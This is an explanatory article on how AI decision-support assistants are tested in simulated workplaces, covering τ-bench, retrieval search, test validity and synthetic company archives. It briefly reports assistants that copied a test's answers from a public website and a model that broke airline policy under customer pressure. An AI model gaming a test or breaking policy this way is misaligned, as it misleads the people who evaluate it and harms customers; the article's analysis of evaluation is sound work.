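# Simulated and real workplaces in the testing of AI decision-support systems

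## AI assistants and the simulated workplaces they are tested in

An AI assistant is a system that answers questions, recommends decisions or takes routine actions for an organisation's staff or customers. Most current ones run on a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) connected to the organisation's own documents and records. The organisation or its supplier usually tests an assistant before staff rely on it. Much of that testing happens in a simulated setting, which is a test environment with a fictional company and customers, and with documents, users, rules or records made for the test.

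The field is the organisation's real work, with its own documents, people and consequences. A high score in a simulation is useful to a manager only so far as it predicts what will happen in the field, and whether it does is open to doubt. Real offices have unclear rules, documents that contradict each other, searches that return the wrong material and checks that miss errors. A simulation may omit or simplify these problems. A single refund request can show where each one arises.

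### A refund request

In an example adapted from a test in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), Mei Davis tells an online shop that the steel water bottle she bought for $54.04 leaks at the lid, and asks for a refund. Davis, the bottle and most of the shop's rules come from the original test. The leak and the shop's internal documents were added for illustration.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an assistant that handles a customer's messages into a model, instructions and tools. The model receives the instructions before the customer's first message, and OpenAI advises companies to write them from existing operating procedures, support scripts and policy documents. The retail policy in τ-bench requires the assistant to verify the customer's identity by email address, or by name and postcode, even if she has already given her user ID. The assistant can accept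 a return only if the order's status is "delivered". The refund must go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already holds, and she must agree to the details before the assistant changes the database.

Suppose the shop's policy also says that it refunds items that do not work, but not items with minor defects. Real policies contain similar wording. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) paraphrases Airbnb's policy as covering an advertised amenity that does not function and excluding minor inconveniences. A shower that runs cold after ten minutes is a close call under that wording.

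A tool is a function in ordinary software. The model calls it by writing its name and the values it needs. The software runs the call and returns the result as text, which is added to the model's input for the next step. Some tools only fetch data, while others take actions, such as changing an order. For Davis, the assistant calls one tool to find her user ID from her email address and another to fetch the order, which shows a delivered bottle, its price and a credit card. It then searches the company's documents for anything about leaking lids. The loop continues until the model writes a message without a tool call. The rules for a retail refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026) prescribe much the same sequence. They also require the agent to refund exactly the amount that the eligibility check authorised, and to escalate the case if the customer is not eligible.

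The result is a recommendation to refund $54.04 to the credit card because the bottle does not work. Such a recommendation often goes to an employee's screen before any action is taken. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a support system in daily use whose operators accept or correct its suggestions. The Alibaba service staff in *Generative AI in Action* (2026) also work with AI-generated suggestions. If the employee accepts the recommendation, the return tool runs and the order's status changes to "return requested". If she overrides it, she might offer Davis a new lid instead. However, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends pausing for human review only for high-risk actions, because sending everything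 to a reviewer produces rubber-stamp approvals.

### How the search works

The search in the middle of this sequence is usually a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means searching a document collection and giving the results to a language model to answer from. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which describes a language model joined to a searchable index of Wikipedia. A company needs something like it because the model was not trained on the company's internal documents, and there are often too many of them to paste into the prompt, the text that the model receives. Anthropic's 2024 guide, *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, puts the threshold at about 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or some 500 pages. Below that, a company can include everything and skip the search. Many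 archives are far bigger. The one that Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) built for *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* has about 500,000 documents, most of them chat messages and emails, and was built to resemble the files of a single technology company.

To prepare the documents, software first cuts each one into chunks, typically of a few hundred tokens. Sun and colleagues mostly use 512, so a 6,000-token returns handbook becomes twelve chunks. The search then ranks chunks rather than whole documents, and there are two common ways to do this.

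Keyword search looks for words that the query and the chunk share. The standard formula, BM25, takes its full name from Okapi, a search system at City University in London in the 1980s and 1990s. For each word in the query, a chunk scores

IDF × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

and the chunk's total is the sum over all the query's words. Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk. IDF measures how rare the word is, and is roughly the logarithm of the number of chunks divided by the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 chunks, a word found in ten of them has a weight of about 4.6 and a word found in 900 has a weight of about 0.1, so "lid" may count for a lot and "order" for almost nothing. The rest of the formula limits the effect of repetition. With k₁ at 1.2 and a chunk of average length, it comes to 0.45 for one occurrence, 0.63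 for two and only 0.89 for ten. The setting b, between 0 and 1, controls how much a long chunk loses for its length.

Vector search compares meanings instead. An embedding model turns text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The software computes the vectors of all chunks in advance and the vector of the query when it arrives. It then ranks the chunks by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) sets out this method. Vector search can match "I want my money back" to a chunk headed "Refund eligibility", although they share no words and BM25 would score that heading zero. It is weaker on exact strings. In Anthropic's example,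 a vector search for "Error code TS-999" may find text about error codes in general, while BM25 finds the code itself.

Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the rankings. The customer-service workflow in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), which is in live use, does this with a company's FAQ articles. Another model then re-sorts the candidates by how well each fits the question, and the system combines the best ones with fixed business rules before it decides. Whatever the method, only the k best results, the "top k", go into the prompt with the customer's question, and the model writes its answer from those. Anthropic settled on k = 20, while *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses ten. With k = 10, a chunk ranked eleventh doesn't reach the model unless the assistant searches again in other words.

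Each of the four conditions enters Davis's case at a different point. Policy ambiguity, where the text of a rule allows more than one defensible decision in a case, enters with the instructions, since a dripping lid could count as a bottle that does not work or as a minor defect. The archive may hold contradictory documents, which are records that cannot both be true or both be in force for the case. For example, a help page might give Davis 30 days to return the bottle while a staff notice gives her 14. Retrieval noise is irrelevant, misleading or missing material in the search results the model receives. It enters with the top k, where cleaning tips for glass bottles might crowd out a notice about a faulty batch of lids. A verification failure occurs when a person or program checking an output passes a wrong one or rejects a right one. It happens at the end of the case if the employee approves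 a refund of $64.04 without opening the order.

### A test of the τ-bench type

Yao and colleagues, who work at the customer-service AI company Sierra, built τ-bench to test whether an assistant can deal with a customer while following a company's rules. The retail version has an invented database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. It also has tools for reading and changing the database, a written policy and 115 tasks. Each task consists of an instruction for the customer, which the assistant never sees, and a gold answer, which is the answer or action that Yao and colleagues recorded as correct. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that several later tests, including τ²-bench and IntellAgent, share this structure.

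A language model simulates the customer. In the original task, Davis's instruction includes her name, her postcode and her request to return the water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her the most money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The instruction also describes her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so the assistant has to work out that the return saves her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. The gold answer consists of those two figures and a single tool call that returns the bottle and refunds her credit card.

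At the start of a run, a program loads the database in its original state and the simulated user writes an opening message. The assistant replies or calls a tool, up to a limit of 30 actions. When the simulated user signals that the conversation is over, the program compares the database with the one that the gold answer would have produced and checks that "54.04" and "41.64" appear in the assistant's messages. If both checks succeed, the run passes; otherwise it fails, with no partial credit. The assistant can phrase things and look things up as it likes, because neither changes the database.

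Grading of this kind only works if each task has exactly one right outcome, so after drafting each instruction, Yao and colleagues ran an assistant on it, read the transcript and rewrote any part that left the customer free to answer in two ways. They then ran every retail task more than 40 times and re-examined those on which the assistant rarely or never succeeded.

Because the simulated user words its messages differently each time, the same assistant can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Yao and colleagues therefore repeat each task and report pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed. If c out of n runs of a task succeeded, the estimate for that task is

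C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and the overall score is the average across tasks. An assistant that succeeds in six runs out of eight has a pass^1 of 75%, a pass^2 of 54% and a pass^4 of 21%. Tests of programming ability often report pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which for the same assistant and two attempts is 96%. That makes sense when a programmer can try several solutions and keep the one that works. A customer with a refund request gets one attempt.

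In the retail test, the assistant's instructions contain the whole policy, so the assistant doesn't have to search for it. Shi and colleagues added search. Their simulated bank has 698 documents and 97 tasks, and the assistant has to find the rules and the names of 51 of its tools in the documents. A task requires 18.6 documents on average. Shi and colleagues list these "gold documents" for each task, and in one version of the test they give them to the assistant directly, so that search can't be the cause of a failure. The grade still depends on the final state of the database. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), which uses the same test, a fixed program is enough to grade all but one of the 97 tasks.

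These tests include no one like the employee who checks Davis's refund, and the assistant acts as soon as the simulated customer agrees. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 real people play the τ-bench customers to see what difference simulating the customer makes.

### Why the companies are invented

An organisation could test its assistant on stored real cases instead. This would also be offline evaluation, which covers any test run before or apart from live use. One obstacle is confidentiality. Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) say they invented the data for *CRMArena-Pro*, a test from the business-software company Salesforce, because public business data is lacking, and *OrgForge* (2026) cites legal limits on sharing such data where it exists. CRMArena-Pro fills a working Salesforce system with invented records,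 29,101 for a company that sells to businesses and 54,569 for one that sells to consumers, and puts 4,280 queries to the assistant. Some of these ask for another customer's email address or order details, which the assistant should refuse to give, and if the records were real, every failure on those queries would expose a customer's data.

Real records also lack reliable answers. A stored refund case shows what an employee decided, and as *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* points out, the recorded outcome can be wrong. Researchers who invent an archive can know the answer because they put it there. Sun and colleagues made near-copies of some documents with facts changed and kept track of the pairs, so they had the correct answer to a question about conflicting documents before they asked it. But language models write most of the text in such archives, and *WinSyn*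 (2026) says a generator must preserve consistency over time and between causes and effects, among other things, if anyone is to audit the reference answers.

Simulated tests are also cheap. In 2024 a τ-bench retail conversation cost Yao and colleagues $0.38 for the assistant and $0.23 for the simulated customer. The tests are repeatable too. The pass^k metric requires repeated attempts at the same task from the same starting point, which real customers cannot provide. Developers can also make invented data deliberately harder or easier. *SynthCorp* (2026) gives this as a reason to generate company data, since developers using a fixed snapshot of real data cannot adjust the difficulty or target a particular skill.

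Simulated workplaces also avoid putting customers at risk. Salesforce compares CRMArena-Pro to a flight simulator, in which people can learn from mistakes that harm nobody, and presents it as a way for businesses to test assistants on customer complaints or supply problems before they go live. This is a sensible purpose, but Salesforce, which sells AI agents as well as testing them, also describes these environments as "capturing the full complexity of enterprise operations". Yao and colleagues were more modest about theirs. They set out to design the simplest databases, tools and policies they could, because simple rules are easier to keep consistent and make it easier to write down the right answer. That is reasonable for a test that needs exactly one right outcome per task, but it probably makes the simulated shop much tidier than a real one.

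## What it takes for a test result to hold in a workplace

A score from a tidy simulated shop can be useful, depending on what a manager wants to conclude from it. Psychologists call a test valid when its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies this vocabulary to 445 tests of language models. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "external validity", from the theory of experiments. Five kinds of validity matter for a workplace test.

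| Kind | Question | Example from a refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Does the score measure the ability it is named after? | A "refund judgement" score is misleading if the assistant can pass by approving every request. |
| Content | Do the tasks cover all the important parts of the job? | A test without faulty goods omits much of what the desk does. |
| Predictive | Do the scores forecast later results? | The assistants that score best in March make the fewest refund errors in June. |
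| External | Does the result hold for other people and settings? | A success rate from the shop's British customers also holds for its German ones. |
| Ecological | Do the test's conditions resemble real working conditions? | The assistant searches the shop's own untidy archive while customers send half-finished messages. |

*CIRCLE* (2026) distinguishes ecological validity from predictive validity, two things writers often conflate. It seeks ecological validity through settings that approximate everyday life, and predictive power through outcome measures that match real-world outcomes. A manager can judge before launch how closely a test resembles the office, but she needs results from the field to confirm that the test predicts anything.

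A simulated workplace can resemble a real one in some respects and not in others. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) lists workflow, data, users, permissions, incentives, time horizons and consequences. Salesforce's CRMArena-Pro, for instance, has realistic software but invented customers.

A high pass^k is a sign that a score is consistent, but the score isn't necessarily valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a test can reproduce the same score while covering too little of what it is supposed to measure.

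### Memorised questions and later changes

A score can also be misleading if the model saw the test's questions and answers in its training text and recalls the answers instead of working them out. *Reality Check* (2025) lists this problem, usually called contamination, among the causes of falsely high scores. Assistants with web access can also look answers up. Kirgis and colleagues describe some that found a test's dataset on a public website and copied from it. New questions solve this problem, but they don't make a test valid. If the shop writes a new test, it might still contain no disputed refunds.

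The other problem is change after launch. A test may predict the first month's results well and then go out of date because the shop shortens its returns period or the supplier replaces the model, and the remedy is to retest. Such changes can happen quickly. According to Kirgis and colleagues, more than half the tasks in Online Mind2Web, a test that uses live websites, changed in some way within a year.

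### Splitting the score by type of case

Suppose the shop sorts its cases into types so that every case belongs to exactly one. Then

overall success = Σ (share of cases of type i × success rate on type i)

where Σ means adding up over all the types. A case that is both ambiguous and poorly retrieved needs a type of its own, or a rule that assigns it to one of the two, because otherwise it would count twice.

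In a hypothetical example, a simulation has only clean cases, with clear rules, consistent documents and good search results, and the assistant gets 90% of them right. In the field, only 60% of cases are clean.

| Type of case | Share in the field | Success rate | Contribution to overall success | Points lost compared with 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60% | 90% | 54.00 | 0 |
| Ambiguous policy | 15% | 50% | 7.50 | 6.00 |
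| Contradictory documents | 10% | 60% | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| Poorly retrieved | 15% | 55% | 8.25 | 5.25 |
| All cases | 100% | | 75.75 | 14.25 |

The assistant succeeds on 75.75% of real cases, although it does exactly as well on clean ones as the simulation indicated. The last column shows where an improvement would help most. Contradictory documents lower the overall success rate half as much as ambiguous rules do, mainly because they are rarer.

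If employees check the assistant's work, correct 40% of its errors and never change a right answer to a wrong one, the error rate falls from 24.25% to about 14.6% of all cases. They would have to correct about 59% of the errors to reach the 10% error rate expected from the simulation.

This simulation is flawed because it leaves types out. Microsoft (2026) similarly warns programmers that a model excellent with Django, a popular web framework, might be mediocre with a company's internal framework, which no public test includes.

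A simulation can also include every type but in the wrong shares. If the fictional test had equal numbers of all four types, the assistant would score 63.75%, which is 12 points too low. This error is probably common, because designers who want a challenging test have a reason to add hard cases. Wrong shares can also hide differences between assistants. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 tasks from the airline version of τ-bench in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had roughly equal overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to break the policy under pressure, a difference that would show up at an airline with many insistent customers.

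Even when a test includes the right types of case in the right proportions, the simulated cases may be easier or harder than the real ones. For example, a simulated customer who gives her order number without being asked makes a clean case easier. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment with τ-bench's retail tasks in which assistants did worse with simulated customers than with real people on hard tasks, but better on moderately hard ones.

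The test and the workplace may define success differently. Palia and colleagues describe an automatic grader for customer support that rewards a completed refund without checking whether the customer controls the account or whether the policy allows the refund. In software, *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a review of 296 code changes written by AI. The software's maintainers would have accepted them at a rate about 24 percentage points below the automated test scores.

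Changing the definition of the correct answer can change a test result a great deal, even when the cases stay the same. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) tests methods that predict how many more cycles an engine will run before it fails. Published papers usually cap the true answer at 125 cycles before calculating the error, and by that rule three of four methods miss by 13.7 to 18.7 cycles. When the researchers built the four methods to predict the actual remaining life, which is what a maintenance crew needs, the methods missed by 31 to 37 cycles on the same engines.

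### Whether an artificial test can predict

People sometimes dismiss simulated scores on the ground that synthetic data is unrepresentative. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The test's documents, records and customers are artificial.
2. Artificial material differs from the material of real work.
3. If the material differs, the assistant's success rate differs too.
4. If the success rate differs, the score cannot predict performance at work.

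Invented records surely differ from real ones in some way, but a simulated score can still predict performance at work. A difference in material changes the success rate only if it affects how the assistant handles the case or how the grader marks it. Changing Mei Davis's name and replacing her bottle with a flask would leave her refund just as hard to decide, but deleting the staff notice that contradicts the help page would make the case easier.

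Prediction also doesn't require equal success rates. Suppose three assistants score 90%, 80% and 70% in a simulation and 75%, 65% and 55% at work. The simulation is 15 points too high each time, but it ranks the assistants correctly, and a manager who knows the usual difference can estimate the field result. The fictional test with equal numbers of each type can still predict the field result, even if every document in it is invented. Its raw score of 63.75% is wrong, but the shop can sort a sample of real cases to find the true share of each type, then weight the test's success rates by those shares to get the correct figure, 75.75%.

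A test built from real material can still be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a real mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers. A shop that tests its assistant only on old complaints that reached a manager would make a similar mistake.

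Designers of simulations rarely show that their tests predict anything, which is a weaker objection to simulations but a valid one. Of the 445 tests that Bean and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only constructed ones. That alone would not matter much, but only 31.2% came with a comparison to a more realistic setting. These were academic tests from 2018 to 2024, and companies' private tests may be better or worse. Palia and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, conclude that developers must establish, not assume, that a result transfers to their product. Even if it does, a change that raises the test score may not improve live results.

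### How tests understate performance

Tests can also make an assistant look worse than it would be at work. Kirgis and colleagues collected many examples by reading logs, the step-by-step records of what an assistant did during a test. Some involve limits on run length. An assistant that needs 31 actions to finish Davis's refund fails under τ-bench's 30-action limit, but a real shop could let it continue or pass the nearly finished case to an employee.

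Token budgets, which cap the amount of text a model can process in a run, have the same effect. In one set of cybersecurity tests that Kirgis and colleagues cite, performance rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in tokens, up to 50 million. A smaller budget would therefore have produced a lower score for the same model.

Whether a step limit in a test understates an assistant's performance in the workplace depends on the workplace's own limits. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in the survey of 306 practitioners from *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 68% of agents in production run for at most ten steps before a person has to intervene. A company with a ten-step limit would gain nothing from a test with a longer one. However, a person at that company can help after the tenth step, and a test of the assistant alone leaves out that help.

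Test results also depend on the software around the model. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, raised a model's performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% by installing missing programming packages. *AlphaEval* (2026), whose tasks come from companies' production work, ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, in two coding agents. The model scored 64.41 out of 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex. A company that tested the model in Codex and then used it in Claude Code could get better results than the test suggested. Grading can also be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues report that overly strict rules for numerical answers on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy. Some tests also count a refusal as a failure, even though the model might have been able to do the task.

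For their own study, Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-bench's airline version, using results from 13 models. They first looked for tasks that nearly every model failed, particularly those where the more capable models did worse. They then used language models to review the logs and assess whether each failure was justified, and checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the gold answer conflicted with the airline's written policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one of the last eight, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

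Without the 25 faulty tasks, the models' average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that the models averaged only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, which made up half the test. Deciding which tasks are faulty takes some judgement. A team at Amazon flagged 24, 20 of which were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. The higher score is a better measure of what the models can do on this test, but it doesn't estimate how they would do at a real airline, where the mix of cases would be different.

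### The "37% gap"

Many articles put a single number on the difference between tests and real work. Firstsource's *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test* reports a 37% gap between laboratory benchmarks and real-world deployment, and says the research behind it drew on production data from AWS and other companies. Kili Technology attributes the same number to "aggregated enterprise deployment data", and the AI Accelerator Institute attributes it to research from late 2025.

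That research is a paper by Mehta (2025), *Beyond Accuracy*, which took its number for the gap from a 2024 AWS report rather than measuring it, and credited the report to the wrong authors. The report, *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration*, is by Shu, Das and colleagues (2024) and compared two designs for an assistant. In one, a supervising model divided the work among several specialist models. In the other, a single model had all the tools and did all the work. Both designs ran on the same invented scenarios, 30 in each of three fields, and language models played the customer, produced the tools' results and graded the conversations.

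In software development, the team of models succeeded in 90% of scenarios and the single model in 53%, a difference of 37 percentage points, or 11 of 30 scenarios. The difference was smaller for travel planning (30 points) and mortgages (10 points). Shu and colleagues did not measure performance in production, so the 37-point difference is between two designs in one simulation.

Mehta reports that the paper's framework predicts "production success" better than accuracy alone, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.41. For the measure of success, 15 specialists looked at test results and rated each assistant's readiness for deployment on a five-point scale, so this is not a field measurement either.

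Solozobov warns that widely repeated claims about deployment gaps are often taken from summaries whose denominators do not match the claim. For example, estimates of the share of organisations with AI agents in production range from 2% to 57.3%, depending on what the survey counts as production.

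## How synthetic company records differ from real ones

Many of the differences that could make a synthetic archive a poor guide to a real one come from how developers write the records. Sun and colleagues, who released EnterpriseRAG-Bench in May 2026, describe their method in detail and compare the result with a real company's files.

### Building an archive from an outline

The archive belongs to Redwood Inference, a fictional AI software company. Before any documents existed, Sun and colleagues worked with a language model on an outline containing a company overview, a list of major initiatives, an employee directory with reporting lines, and a folder structure for each of nine source types. The folders include notes for the model on what belongs in them. The GitHub folders, for instance, hold only proposed code changes with reviewers' comments.

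The nine document types are chat, email, two kinds of ticket, shared files, customer records, meeting transcripts, code reviews and wiki pages. Chat and email make up about 80% of the 511,962 documents and wiki pages only 1%, on the assumption that employees write far more messages than reference pages.

The initiatives were then divided into projects of about 100 documents each. For each document, the model received the company overview and a list of the project's other documents, and it could open the ones it had already written. A ticket can therefore mention a meeting whose transcript is elsewhere in the archive.

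Supplying that much material for half a million documents would have cost too much, but a model with little guidance repeats itself. When Sun and colleagues requested 100 documents and supplied only the company overview, a language model used as a judge rated over 40% as very similar to another document in the set. The requests are nearly identical, so the model keeps producing the few themes that the overview makes most likely. Duplication on that scale would spoil a full-sized test, since a question meant to have one source document might have hundreds.

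The remedy was "topic scaffolding". The model first divided each source type into topics and subtopics, with a target number of documents for each, until no branch held more than 500 documents. When it later wrote a document, it received the file names of the others in the same branch, which steered it towards a different subject. Leaving out the employee directory kept the cost down but caused a defect described below.

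Sun and colleagues' synthetic archive was too clean at first, so they added four kinds of noise. They moved 5% of the documents to random folders within the same source type. A language model moved another 3% to plausible but wrong folders, which is closer to how people misfile things. It also wrote near-copies of documents with altered facts, sometimes in a different source type, so that a chat thread might update a customer record. Finally, it added informal files to a few odd folders, such as a chat folder for memes. The percentages are design choices, and a real archive could have far more or far fewer misfiled documents.

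### Fixing the truth first

Language models also make factual mistakes as they write, and in an archive these can spread. Jeffrey Flynt, who built *OrgForge*, demonstrated this with ten invented technical incidents. In one arm, a model wrote five documents about each incident, each without seeing the others. In another, it could see the earlier documents as it wrote each new one. This raised the documents' agreement on names, components and ticket numbers from 0.65 to 0.85 on a scale of 0 to 1. Their fidelity to the original description of the incident hardly changed, at 0.53 and 0.54. Flynt concludes that when the first document gives a made-up cause, the later ones repeat it, and the archive becomes consistent but wrong.

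*OrgForge* avoids this by keeping the facts in an ordinary program. Language models propose what each department will do on a given day, and the program rejects proposals that break its rules, such as a celebration while the company's systems are failing. The program records every accepted event in a log, and a language model then writes chat messages, tickets and emails from the logged facts.

In one of Flynt's examples, a database fault lasts 62.3 hours and touches three calendar days. The program looks up which customers depend on the database, marks one customer's renewal as at risk and triggers a complaint email. It also calculates a credit on the customer's invoice, which is 2% of the $5,000 monthly fee for each day after the first:

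$5,000 × 0.02 × 2 = $200

A language model writes the complaint but can't change the $200. Documents made this way scored 0.996 for fidelity, partly because the model's instructions contain the same facts that the score checks for. The score is evidence that the documents match the log, but it is little evidence of whether they resemble a real company's documents.

To build *WinSyn*, Microsoft researchers instead write the answers before the emails. They start from a short account of a project, such as a newsletter or a blog post, and expand it into tasks and then into daily diaries of who did what. They write the questions and answers from the diaries. A model then writes the emails, which may add detail but may not change any answer.

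A later email may still contradict an earlier one, for example because the team reversed a design decision, but the emails must record and explain the reversal. The researchers afterwards add misleading messages in which someone misstates a fact, but a later message must correct it so that the final version matches the frozen answer. A language model checks that these messages would not change any answer.

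In all these projects, the developers decide what is true before or separately from writing the documents that an assistant will search, so every planned disagreement has a known resolution. *SynthCorp*'s developers at Google, for example, keep a hidden log of every business event.

This design tends to exclude disagreements that nobody has settled. The help page, for example, gives Mei Davis 30 days to return her bottle, while the staff notice gives her 14. An invented shop's log would show when the notice replaced the page. In a real shop, two managers might each follow a different document, and the author of the notice might have left. There would then be no right answer to look up until someone at the shop decided which rule applied.

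Quality checks remove more cases of this sort. Sun and colleagues took most of their answers from single documents, so another of the 500,000 documents might answer the same question better or differently. They used three search systems to look for such documents and discarded the questions that needed correcting. *Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generated 64,900 simulated work tasks for training AI agents and rejected any task whose checker still failed to separate valid from invalid work after several repairs. Both rules are sensible if the aim is reliable grading, but along with badly made tasks they would remove any that are hard to grade because people at work would also disagree about them.

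A developer who fixes the truth first can still leave a question open, for example by writing into the log that the shop never settled its returns period and making "ask a manager" the gold answer. Existing tests already do something similar with missing information. In EnterpriseRAG-Bench, 20 of the 500 questions have no answer in the archive, and the assistant passes by pointing that out. *WinSyn*, by contrast, has only answerable questions.

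Synthetic archives also contain unplanned contradictions. *SynthCorp* reports that a language model audited its generated companies and found that 3.6% of the generating steps broke their specifications in the six smaller companies, and 7.1% in the largest. In most of these cases, a document's figures, status codes or descriptions contradicted the database. Unnoticed errors in memos are realistic, but real staff have no equivalent of the test's gold answers, which come from querying the database and so are right even where a memo is wrong.

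### A comparison with one real archive

Sun and colleagues work at Onyx, itself an AI software company. They compared the invented archive with some of Onyx's own records and with BrowseComp-Plus, a collection of web pages on many subjects. They measured how alike the documents were by cosine similarity, as a vector search does.

The first measure is the average similarity between each of 1,000 documents from a collection and its ten nearest neighbours. For the others, a program sorted each collection into ten clusters by meaning. Similarity was then averaged over 1,000 random pairs of documents from the same cluster and over 1,000 from different clusters. The last row below is the difference between those two averages.

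| Average similarity | EnterpriseRAG-Bench | Onyx | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten nearest neighbours | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Same cluster | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Different clusters | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Same minus different | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The first row is the best evidence that the benchmark is realistic. When a document's neighbours are very close to it in meaning, a search can return many plausible but wrong results. Documents in the invented archive are as close to their neighbours as those in the real one, while the web pages are much easier to tell apart.

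The match may be less exact than it looks, because nearest-neighbour similarity depends on the size of the archive. When Sun and colleagues sampled the invented archive, from 5,000 documents up to the full set, similarity rose with sample size. They don't give the size of the Onyx collection. If it is much smaller than the invented archive, the fair comparison is with an invented sample of the same size. That sample would score below 0.83, which would mean that documents in the real archive are more similar to their nearest neighbours than those in the invented one.

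The largest difference, shown in the third row, is that two documents on different subjects are much more alike at Redwood Inference than at Onyx. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty writing realistic peripheral and off-topic material. They argue that the difference hardly affects the test, because most search systems discard such material easily, and that the invented archive therefore behaves like a larger one. That is plausible for questions about the company's main business, but the similarity figures can't confirm it.

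The last row is less favorable to the benchmark. Sun and colleagues expected company archives to divide into topics more cleanly than the web does, and Onyx's archive does, scoring 0.20 against the web's 0.09. The invented archive scores 0.11, much closer to the web pages than to Onyx. Its clusters are also more uniform in size and tightness than Onyx's on a two-dimensional map of the documents, probably because the topic scaffolding that prevents duplicates also makes the archive too regular.

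These measures also do not capture whether the documents are true, current or authoritative. The help page that gives 30 days and the notice that gives 14 would be close neighbours whether or not the shop had ever decided which one applies.

The comparison includes only one real company, which is in the same industry as the invented one. Its employees built the benchmark and may have modelled Redwood Inference, perhaps unintentionally, on the archive they knew. The figures make it reasonable to use EnterpriseRAG-Bench as a rough stand-in for a technology company's files, but they might be very different for an insurer with thousands of nearly identical claim forms, or for Davis's shop. Some projects have no such comparison. *WinSyn*, for example, acknowledges that it did not measure how closely its emails resemble real ones.

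A developer without access to a real archive can compare invented records with general statistics about businesses. Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues (2026), in *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon*, describe a commercial generator that uses 13 such statistics as targets, including the mix of urgent and routine support tickets and the spread of deal sizes. Its average realism score across 23 invented companies rose from 60.3 to 99.1 out of 100 when they replaced its older methods with the current ones. But the score is based on the same targets the generator uses, so a high score mainly shows that the generator hits them. Three of the 13 targets are estimates for which Gruenbaum and colleagues found no source.

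### Signs that a machine wrote the records

Gruenbaum and colleagues also wrote a program that checks for common signs of synthetic data, such as names that differ only by a number, evenly spaced timestamps, and customers who all have the same number of tickets. It flagged 55.2% of the records made with the older methods. In one large company, 74,167 lines of recorded sales calls consisted of just 42 different sentences, and the most common appeared 2,936 times. The program flagged none of the newer records, although one sentence still appears 631 times in that company's calls. Gruenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that the program detects only the patterns it was written to find, and that a reader might notice others.

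Sun and colleagues list several defects in their own synthetic archive. Its chat threads rarely contain tangents, misunderstandings or interruptions, and they are longer than real threads, many of which consist of a single message. Timestamps that should look arbitrary are recognisable numbers such as 123456789, and many company names are variants of "ACME". The archive stores every document as a flat list of labelled fields, so emails lose their nested replies and wiki pages lose their embedded tables and images. Many documents name contributors who are not in the employee directory, because the model wrote them without access to it.

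These defects affect scores differently. The odd timestamps are mostly cosmetic, though they could give a search an accidental clue. The focused chat threads leave the search fewer irrelevant messages to discard but also less realistic clutter to deal with, and these effects may partly cancel out. Flat formats probably make a test easier than real use, where the assistant's software has to extract text from quoted replies and tables before it can search them. The missing contributors barely affect the published questions, because those that depend on people use only the carefully written project documents. A company that used the rest of the archive to test questions such as "Who handles returns?" would get meaningless results.

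Some generated documents are also unusually explicit. In *SynthCorp*, 93% of the documents contain fragments of SQL, the language used to query databases, and 91% of the facts needed for the tasks name the exact table, column or code. *SynthCorp* acknowledges that applying the rule is straightforward once an assistant has found the right document. Someone writing a real policy memo is more likely to say "leave out staff discounts" and assume the reader knows where the database records them.

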